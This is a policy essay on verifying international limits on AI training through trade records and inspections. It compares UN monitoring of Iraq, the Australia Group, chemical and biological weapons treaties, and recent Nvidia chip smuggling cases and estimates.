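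During this period Iraq bought at least 380 engines for SA-2 missiles through its own trading companies and a foreign one. It used imported parts to make the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC judged prohibited in February 2003. Iraq also ordered guidance components and equipment for making and testing them. UNMOVIC reconstructed Iraq's buying network from late declarations, inspections, interviews and data recovered from Iraqi computers.

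Iraq acquired DNA sequencers and corrosion-resistant chemical equipment without UN permission, but UNMOVIC found that it had used them for permitted work. The rule presuming that undeclared goods were for weapons would have been wrong in these cases, even though Iraq had broken its duty to report them.

UNMOVIC concluded that reliable monitoring would need export controls in all supplier countries, notifications of sales and on-site checks. The engine purchases support this view, although an inspection agency could be expected to favour inspections. Supplier governments had continued to submit reports for almost four years, but this did not prevent Iraq from building a prohibited missile.

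## The Australia Group and the missing inspections of the Biological Weapons Convention

UN inspectors could trace a fermenter to an Iraqi plant and go inside because the Security Council had given them that right after Iraq lost a war. A government deciding whether to license the export of a fermenter normally has only paperwork to go on, and it can't see what happens to the machine after delivery. Since 1985, a growing number of exporting countries have coordinated these decisions through the Australia Group, which deals with goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons.

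Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check some of what happens to chemicals after delivery. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so control of biological materials and equipment depends much more on export licensing.

### How the Australia Group works

In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. According to the Australia Group's *History*, several countries then began to require export licences for certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, and Russia does not take part.

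The group added biological weapons to its work in 1991 (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Its members now share five control lists, which cover ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also include related software and technology.

The Australia Group describes itself as an informal arrangement whose participants take on no legally binding obligations. Australia provides a permanent chair and a small secretariat, and the members agree on changes by consensus. Each government applies the lists through its own law and issues its own licences. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the decision to allow an export remains each government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

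### What a licensing officer learns

When a manufacturer in a member country applies to sell a fermenter to a vaccine company abroad, under the Guidelines the licensing officer considers whether the stated use makes sense for this buyer, whether the buyer or its brokers have been involved in illegal purchases, and whether another government has refused them before. The officer also considers the recipient country's biological activities and export controls, and whether a broker can supply an authenticated certificate that names the final user. The government should refuse the licence if it concludes that the fermenter is for a weapons programme or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

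If a member government refuses an application, it tells the other members in confidence. Under the group's "no undercut" rule, another member that receives an essentially identical application may approve it only after consulting the government that refused. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one country after another until one approves, and it reassures manufacturers that a foreign competitor will not simply take the sale.

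However, the rule requires only consultation, not consent. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee (the party that receives the goods). A buyer who sets up a new company to receive the fermenter may therefore avoid the rule, unless an officer recognises the buyer behind the new company.

The Guidelines also cover unlisted goods. An exporter needs permission if its government warns that the goods may be for chemical or biological weapons, and an exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it. These rules, known as catch-all controls, are a form of end-use control, a licence requirement triggered by what an item will be used for. They help when a buyer orders equipment just below the listed specifications, but only if the government or the exporter has learned what the buyer intends.

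The "no undercut" rule does not apply to catch-all refusals. Members share these refusals when relevant, but another member can approve the same sale without consulting anyone. Coordination is therefore weakest when members are worried about how ordinary goods will be used, which is the kind of concern a limit on AI training would raise.

Two other provisions deal with ways of disguising a sale. The first covers unlisted products that contain a listed component, if the component is the principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. A control on AI chips would need something similar, because chips are often shipped inside servers. The second covers whole plants designed to make chemical or biological agents. A network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s, and Brockmann writes that its exposure led to much stricter controls.

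Even a careful licensing officer sees only part of what a buyer acquires, because the officer mainly sees applications to one government and the rules for consulting other governments concern refusals. If a buyer places modest orders in four countries and all four approve them, nobody is required to add them up. UNSCOM could add up Iraq's purchases of growth medium because it had information from suppliers in several countries.

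The officer also learns little about what happens after the sale. Under the Guidelines, officers should ask whether a buyer has diverted earlier purchases, but no one gains the right to enter the buyer's plant and check. Iraq's false certificate for the Al Hakam fermenter would have seemed to answer the officer's question.

### Inspections of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, combines trade data with inspections. Its 193 members send yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, with stricter checks for those that pose a greater risk, as the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and substances easily used as weapons, all with few or no peaceful uses. Industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

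The declaration requirements below come from the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, and the inspection figures from the OPCW (2025).

| Type of site | What states declare about the chemicals | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | production, acquisition, consumption, storage, imports, exports | 11 | 21 |
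| Schedule 2 | production, processing, consumption, imports, exports | 42 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | production, imports, exports | 10 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | not a scheduled category; states declare the plants | 137 | 8 |

These declarations contain most of a material balance for a Schedule 2 chemical. The OPCW can add a country's production and imports, subtract its consumption and exports, and expect the remainder to be in storage. It cannot do this for a Schedule 3 chemical, because states do not declare consumption. A register of AI chip sales would likewise show how many chips arrived but not how much anyone used them.

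More than two-thirds of the industry inspections were at the plants in the last row, which make organic chemicals outside the three schedules. Inspectors visit these plants because some could switch to making scheduled chemicals with the equipment they already have. An export-control officer may never see an application from such a plant, particularly if it bought its equipment domestically. The main reason to inspect a data centre full of lawfully purchased chips is also what it could be used to do.

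The system still depends heavily on states declaring the right sites. Members can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory that they suspect of a breach, but none did in 2024. In Syria, an OPCW team began trying to resolve gaps and contradictions in the government's declarations in 2014 and was still trying when that government fell in December 2024.

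### When export and import figures disagree

Both the exporting and the importing state declare a transfer, so the OPCW can compare their figures. In an example from the OPCW (2022), one state declares exporting 55 tonnes of a chemical to another, which declares importing only 20 tonnes from it, leaving 35 tonnes unexplained.

Such discrepancies are common. States declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2019, 817 of them above the declaration thresholds, according to OPCW figures in *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows*, a paper by the Stimson Center, a US research institute. The declared figures disagreed for 581 of the 817, or 71 per cent, and the discrepancies involved 92 countries. The paper reports similar rates for earlier years.

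It is very unlikely that most of these transfers involved diversion to weapons. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can appear in the exporter's declaration for one year and the importer's for the next. Governments have also counted imports and exports in different ways, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) notes that the treaty's members have adopted guidance to make their methods more consistent. Some importing governments may lack the legal power to collect the data. In August 2025 the OPCW (2025) counted 130 members whose laws covered all the initial measures the treaty requires and 36 whose laws covered some. The other 27 had not passed such laws or had not reported them.

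Frequent innocent errors make a real diversion hard to spot. If five of the 581 discrepancies had concealed a diversion, an investigator who checked one discrepancy at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of picking one of those five.

The data are also less detailed than those in Iraq's export-import mechanism, where a unique number connected the buyer's and seller's reports on each sale. In the OPCW's example, the two states compare yearly totals, so the missing 35 tonnes could be one large shipment or the sum of many small errors. Timing is another problem. According to the OPCW (2026), 69 states with activities to declare and seven with none filed their declarations for 2024 by the deadline, and a similar number filed on time the next year. Even if every state filed promptly and accurately, an annual comparison could not stop a three-month training run.

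### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no equivalent of the OPCW. During negotiations in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and Western governments generally thought such weapons had limited military value, so they accepted a treaty without inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

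Biology would also have been harder to inspect than chemistry. A chemical weapons programme needs large quantities of particular ingredients, so comparing tonnages makes sense. Microbes reproduce, so the amount a laboratory starts with is a poor guide to how much it could have later. The equipment is also common in civilian work, as UNSCOM found in Iraq.

Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, argues in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the treaty has worked better than its reputation suggests. Biological weapons spread less widely than many people feared, and he gives the Convention much of the credit. This is plausible, but a treaty that discourages most states from building a weapon may still be unable to catch a state that builds one.

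### What export controls could have detected in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that also made real medical products. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Other countries learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly through an accident and a defector. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed, and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat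 institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

Trade records do not seem to have played much part in any of this. The Australia Group covered only chemicals until 1991, so the Soviet case does not test it directly. But Western countries had restricted sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union since about 1950, so their officials had been examining Soviet purchases for decades.

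Export control lists for biological goods would probably not have changed much. The Soviet Union had its own collections of microbes, trained its own scientists and could build much of its own equipment. When it bought from abroad, the buyer could be an institute that also did real medical work. An export official might have noticed an odd order or blocked the sale of a particularly good machine, but could not have worked out the size of the weapons programme from its few imports.

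Site visits revealed more. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat facilities and came away convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, although their hosts denied it. But they knew where to go largely because of the defector Pasechnik, and they got in only after their governments pressed the Soviet leadership. Without him, inspectors might have had to choose among a very large number of laboratories.

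### The verification talks of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the Convention's members tried to add inspections. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. By 1993 the experts had assessed 21 measures, including satellite images, data on transfers, interviews, sampling and continuous on-site monitoring. They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that some would be useful, especially in combination.

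Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. The US government argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator but would put companies' trade secrets and the country's biological defence work at risk. It also worried about the effect on export controls. Brockmann writes that the Australia Group had become a major point of contention in the negotiations after the group expanded into biology.

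Iraq supports part of the American argument. UN inspectors failed to recognise Al Hakam as a weapons plant in 1991, although they had much stronger powers than the protocol would have provided. A routine visit to a well-prepared site could easily have missed a weapons programme too, and the host could then have cited the visit as evidence of innocence.

Yet a visit can be useful even if it does not expose a weapons programme, because the host has to prepare a cover story that later inspectors can check against the equipment, staff and records. Such contradictions eventually helped UNSCOM make its case against Iraq. The American objections were therefore stronger against relying on random visits than against inspections in general. After the talks collapsed, other countries still depended on accidents or defectors to reveal a weapons programme.

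### The working group created in 2022

Members did not seriously return to verification until the Convention's review conference in 2022, when they set up a new working group. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, national laws, scientific developments and international cooperation (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, wrote that members could discuss any subject, including legally binding measures (reprinted in IDSA, 2025).

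The working group decides by consensus, so one country can block its report. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) records that the group failed to finish in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February. In August 2026 it again adopted only a procedural report. By then delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

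That percentage may overstate how close a deal is, because it measures the amount of text, and the hardest disputes can be over a few words. Some of the agreement was also only informal. When the chair tried to confirm such passages in the formal session that August, delegations objected to the first one. Even formal agreement is provisional, because states can go back on any paragraph if they do not accept the whole report.

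Delegates agreed on most of a list of verification topics for future discussion, but still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, a point the United States had raised. The draft proposes another working group to continue the discussion, so agreement at the last session, due on 7–11 December 2026, would not create an inspectorate. Members would take up the report at their next review conference in 2027. Bencini, who was generally optimistic, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

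### Delay, cost and the right to trade

Defenders of export controls mostly argue that licensing can slow a determined state and make its programme more expensive, rather than stop it. Iraq's experience gives them some support, since licensing pushed it into using more middlemen, each of whom had to be paid and could expose a purchase.

Iraq still made biological weapons, using equipment it already had. This is a good argument against relying on licences alone, but not for abolishing them. The delay they cause can be valuable if other governments use the time to investigate or apply pressure. It is worth much less if nobody is investigating, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent inspectorate to do so.

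Stricter controls can also make a programme harder to detect. A buyer who expects a refusal may stop applying for licences and use smugglers or learn to make the equipment domestically. Licensing officers then have fewer records, even though the controls are denying goods as intended.

Many developing countries object to the controls for a different reason. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention also promises cooperation in peaceful biology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar provision. During the chemical negotiations, non-aligned countries argued that the new treaty would not allow barriers to trade in chemicals. In their view, a group of mostly richer countries decides in private which equipment everyone else may buy, and a vaccine company that cannot get a fermenter has no international body to appeal to. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the UN General Assembly passed *Promoting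 international cooperation on peaceful uses*, a resolution that China proposed and that many states understood as a criticism of such groups. No Australia Group member voted for it, according to Brockmann, but Kazakhstan, the only outside country to have formally committed to the group's rules, voted for it each time.

The group replies that both conventions oblige their members not to help anyone acquire these weapons, and that its rules are not meant to obstruct peaceful trade. In a statement published by the Acronym Institute, members argued that licensing lets legitimate trade expand "unhampered by proliferation fears", since companies can sell sensitive equipment with less worry about where it will end up. Most member countries refuse very few license applications.

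The small number of refusals suggests that the controls are not a general blockade. But the figure leaves out buyers who gave up because of the paperwork or never found a willing seller. Outsiders also cannot judge whether particular refusals were fair, because the details are confidential. The legal position is unclear too. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on the cooperation provision, points out that each state can decide for itself what the provision requires. The group's case is harder to make when governments use export controls for economic advantage as well as security, which Brockmann says they increasingly do.

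This argument has also delayed the talks on the Convention. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge export refusals, while exporting countries insist on having the final say. In August 2026 delegates agreed on one paragraph about trade restrictions, mainly by recalling statements from earlier conferences, but left part of the issue open.

At the same session, India asked that any verification arrangements treat all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Inspections can treat members more equally than export licensing can, because inspectors can visit plants in the countries that sell equipment as well as in those that buy it. A licensing officer checks only the foreign customer, even if the manufacturer's own country has many more of the same machines.

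## What the smuggling of Nvidia chips shows about tracking shipments

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. To enforce the restrictions, officials mainly need to know who received the chips and where they are now, not what the chips compute. Shipment records are best suited to showing recipients and locations, so trade monitoring should be easier to use here than for verifying a training limit, but the results so far are poor. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

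### From the chip factory to the user

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC makes and packages most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that a chip may go through several rounds of testing, sometimes in another country, before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which add other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described this chain to senators, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Distributors may resell the servers along the way, and a data centre may rent its machines to users in other countries.

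Each company in the chain keeps records, but they leave gaps.

| Who has the chips | Typical records | What the records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | serial numbers, sales to server makers | who finally buys the servers |
| Server maker | parts in each server, invoice, export declaration | whether the named buyer keeps the servers |
| Distributor | purchase and resale invoices, delivery notes | later resales by its customers |
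| Data centre | equipment inventory, electricity bills | servers that never arrived |
| User of rented chips | account and payment details | the person or company behind the account |

Nobody is required to combine these records. Iraq's export-import mechanism gave each sale a number that both governments used in their reports. AI servers have serial numbers, but no international register tracks them between owners. Huang said that chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia knows its own customers well, but most diversion seems to happen several sales later.

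Shipping papers are also reliable only if the shipper is honest about what is in the box. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and mainland China, GZERO Media reports. Once restricted chips are in China, local dealers can sell them legally.

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest smuggling case so far involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, whose allegations no court has yet tested. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and Chang was still a fugitive when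 prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that the three men deceived it too.

Prosecutors say the defendants got "Company-1", a company in South-East Asia, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. If so, the papers for the journey to Company-1 could have been accurate about the goods and the delivery address. The alleged lie was that Company-1 would use the servers itself, and prosecutors say the defendants forged documents to support it.

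Press reports put the size of the scheme at either $2.5 billion or $510 million. The larger figure is what Company-1 spent on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. The smaller is prosecutors' minimum value for the US-assembled servers that allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors have not published a total for diverted servers, but they say in the indictment that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Epoch infers that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

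As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment in Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. Some of the replicas reappeared for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspectors arrived, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

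If the allegations are true, the auditors saw about the right number of boxes with plausible serial numbers while the chips were in another country. They could have checked by choosing a few servers at random, taking them somewhere with enough electricity and switching them on. Even if only half of the servers had been replicas, a random sample of five would have included at least one replica about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). But the test works only if the auditor is honest and chooses the servers.

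Officials also took a long time to bring the case. The alleged shipments of April and May 2025 became public about ten months later, enough time for three consecutive 90-day training runs.

### Servers without a data centre

The indictment does not name Company-1. Bloomberg's sources identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme, and said the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies any business ties with OBON or Super Micro. OBON's chief executive has denied any part in smuggling, according to Head Topics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*.

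Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to run so many servers. They would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, as Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* explains. The 100-megawatt figure is plausible. Epoch estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, a newer and more powerful model than the H100. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts and an H100 about 700, so the chips alone could use:

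40,000 × 1,000 W + 40,000 × 700 W = 68 megawatts

Cooling and the rest of the equipment would account for most of the remainder.

UNSCOM used similar reasoning about Iraq's growth medium. But Iraqi hospitals did not need 195 years' supply, whereas a new cloud company may have good reason to buy servers before its building is ready. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that start-ups can use servers as security to raise money for data-centre space, and that the United States should welcome a start-up's plans to expand in a friendly country rather than treat them as a warning sign.

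This defence is reasonable for one early order but weaker for two years of purchases, because by then a real data centre of this size should have had a building and a power connection. Prosecutors say the people behind the alleged scheme produced false leases to show that Company-1 had enough space, so they apparently expected someone to check. A lease is another document that a buyer can forge. It would have been harder to deceive someone who visited the address or called the electricity company.

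### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

Trade records were more useful in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used a commercial trade database to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, and that the main supplier was the US branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records later put Megaspeed's total imports by November 2025 at $4.6 billion and at least 136,000 chips.

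To find out whether the chips were still there, somebody had to go and count them. Nvidia found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to a press report that Epoch quotes:

136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for

This is a material balance like the one UNSCOM drew up for growth medium. It can reveal that somebody has moved chips but cannot detect a prohibited training run.

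The missing 50,000 chips may not all have gone to China. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before they are installed, and according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, US officials found restricted chips still boxed at a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia may also have counted too early to include the last deliveries. Epoch considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 reached China. The $4.6 billion figure is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, including the machines Nvidia found, though Tom's Hardware treats all of it as hardware that went to China.

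The US Justice and Commerce Departments are conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and Singapore, where the company is based, is looking into possible false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed's chips "did not even enter Singapore", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The local authorities could therefore examine the company's papers but could not count its servers there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The United States has put it on a trade blacklist, which does not require proof in court.

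Megaspeed's owners are also hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A customs declaration can correctly name the company that received the chips without showing who controls it.

Even if Nvidia had found all 136,000 chips, Chinese customers would have been using some of them. Megaspeed leases capacity at many of its sites to Alibaba, and US rules generally allowed such leasing until November 2026.

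### Estimating what nobody recorded

No one knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a more powerful B200 counts as more than two. Epoch thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

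Epoch estimated the total in two ways. First, it collected allegations of diversion from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for claims that might be false and for chips that might not have reached China, then increased it for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

chips smuggled = alleged chips that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

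The last term in this formula, the detection rate, matters most. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, which is roughly Epoch's central assumption, the true total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 10 per cent it is 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it is less than 190,000. Epoch gives the likely range as 10 to 80 per cent in its text, but as 10 to 60 in one of its notes. Epoch based its central assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no good figure for chips.

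The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the list of allegations, and neither has been through a trial. If Megaspeed turned out to have its 50,000 missing chips in a warehouse, the estimate would fall considerably.

Epoch's second method starts from the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle without a dealer. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each typically selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. Epoch's computer simulation seldom combines such extremes, but the wide ranges still make the result uncertain.

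The first method produced a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch averaged them, giving more weight to the first, and got a narrower range than either method alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods have different sources of error, but some of the same smugglers and press reports appear in both, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published range suggests.

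Other estimates support Epoch's less than they seem to. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch's black-market method builds on this work, so similar results do not independently confirm Epoch's estimate.

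Still, Epoch's estimate would have to be far too high for the problem to be small. Even the low end of its range is 29 times the 10,000 H100s that the company in the opening example used to break a training limit. A register of AI chips with gaps this large could miss enough hardware for many companies to do the same.

### Why trade records contain so little of it

C4ADS looked for smuggled chips in trade and procurement records and found far fewer. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It found another 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026.

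Epoch's median estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the average price of the 56 chips, they would cost $14 billion, about a thousand times the value of the 50 shipments. This comparison is rough because older chips are cheaper. But even the $510 million of servers that allegedly left through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025 were worth 38 times as much as the shipments C4ADS traced over three years.

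The two organisations measured different things. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in a document, and it says its totals "almost certainly understate" the real volume. Epoch tried to estimate all smuggling, including the part that left no public trace.

C4ADS could also find only smugglers who described their goods fairly honestly. Anyone with access to the database can search for restricted chips that a seller lists by name on a customs form. But the boxes in the Super Micro case allegedly had no markings. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that restricted chips in the procurement records were often part of large orders for many products from several vendors. More searching would probably find more shipments, but mostly ones with truthful paperwork.

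In the papers C4ADS did find, several valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight cost or insurance, and their declared values were suspiciously round, according to Tom's Hardware. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before US controls became stricter. Gaps like these can help customs officers choose which boxes to open, but they don't prove smuggling, because honest companies also fill in forms badly. Vietnam also has chip-testing plants, so a shipment there from Taiwan may have an innocent purpose.

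Comparing national totals can reveal much larger flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Epoch says the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' customs figures can differ for many ordinary reasons, as the OPCW's figures on chemicals showed. For instance, if a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Singapore dealer who resells it to China, China may record Malaysia as the origin while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. The gap is a good reason to investigate the route, but investigators can't identify any individual seller or shipment from the totals.

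China's own figures were useful here because importing these servers is not a crime in China, so importers had less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Under an international training limit, investigators might have better data than US officials have now, since China could agree to report its imports and let others check them. But a government that planned to break the limit would have a strong reason to leave some imports out of its reports.

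### Checks by sellers and Nvidia's position

Nvidia and its partners already do some checking after a sale. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. But the companies often leave the checking to local salespeople at Nvidia or Super Micro, who have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

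Nvidia eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang testified that Nvidia staff had tried to inspect the boxed servers but "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. GZERO Media dates the decision to June 2025 and says it followed questions from the Commerce Department about a Megaspeed executive. Both accounts may be true. Refusing further sales is a useful response to a blocked inspection, but a supplier cannot force customers to open boxes they already own.

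The hearings also left unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for these checks. According to lawmakers, Huang portrayed Teter as in charge of export compliance, but Teter told them he was not. A seller with financial ties to its customer is a poor substitute for an independent inspector.

Huang used to say that AI servers, which can be the size of a refrigerator and weigh more than a tonne, were too big to smuggle. In August 2026, Taiwan charged several people with smuggling 74 servers to China, allegedly using forklifts and shipping containers. By December, Huang accepted that smuggling was happening. He still said that Nvidia had obeyed US law, had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and had found no proof against Megaspeed.

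His claim about Nvidia's beliefs may well be true, but it helps little in judging the controls, because a seller that does not look closely at its customers will rarely come to believe anything bad about them. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia in its smuggling investigations. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told NPR that the company was cooperating and that investigators did not regard it as a target.

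Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone. On 30 November Nvidia had announced that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use software that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also promised new compliance and security officers and said it would continue its inspections. The software could be much better evidence of where chips are than a delivery address. However, it cannot report from a server that is switched off, and Nvidia's customers may keep servers in boxes for months. Until the installation date passes or somebody opens the box, Nvidia cannot tell from the software whether such a server is waiting in Malaysia or already on its way to China.

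## What a count of chips says about training

If inspectors knew how many AI chips a country had, they could calculate the largest training run it could complete on its own territory in a given time. If that run was too small to break the limit, they would not need to know what any of the chips were doing. But a prohibited run may need only a tiny share of a large country's chips, so even a good count can miss enough chips to carry one out.

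### A national chip account

The count would work like a company's stock records:

chips held = legal imports + domestic production + undeclared arrivals − exports − retired chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about China and technology, estimates the three additions for China.

| Item | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
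| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Sum | about 1.8 million | not given |

The legal import figure is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that publish their revenue. The smuggling figure is much less reliable. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's higher median estimate, 660,000 in all, would raise the sum to about 2 million.

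There is no figure for either exports or retired chips. Exports are probably small. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, said in October 2026 that the company had no plans to sell large numbers abroad while demand at home exceeded supply. Retired chips could matter more. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and if 5 per cent of the total had failed, the true number would be 90,000 lower. A government could also report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. Monitors would therefore want to watch the chips being destroyed, to avoid the problem UNSCOM faced when Iraq said it had melted down its missile engines.

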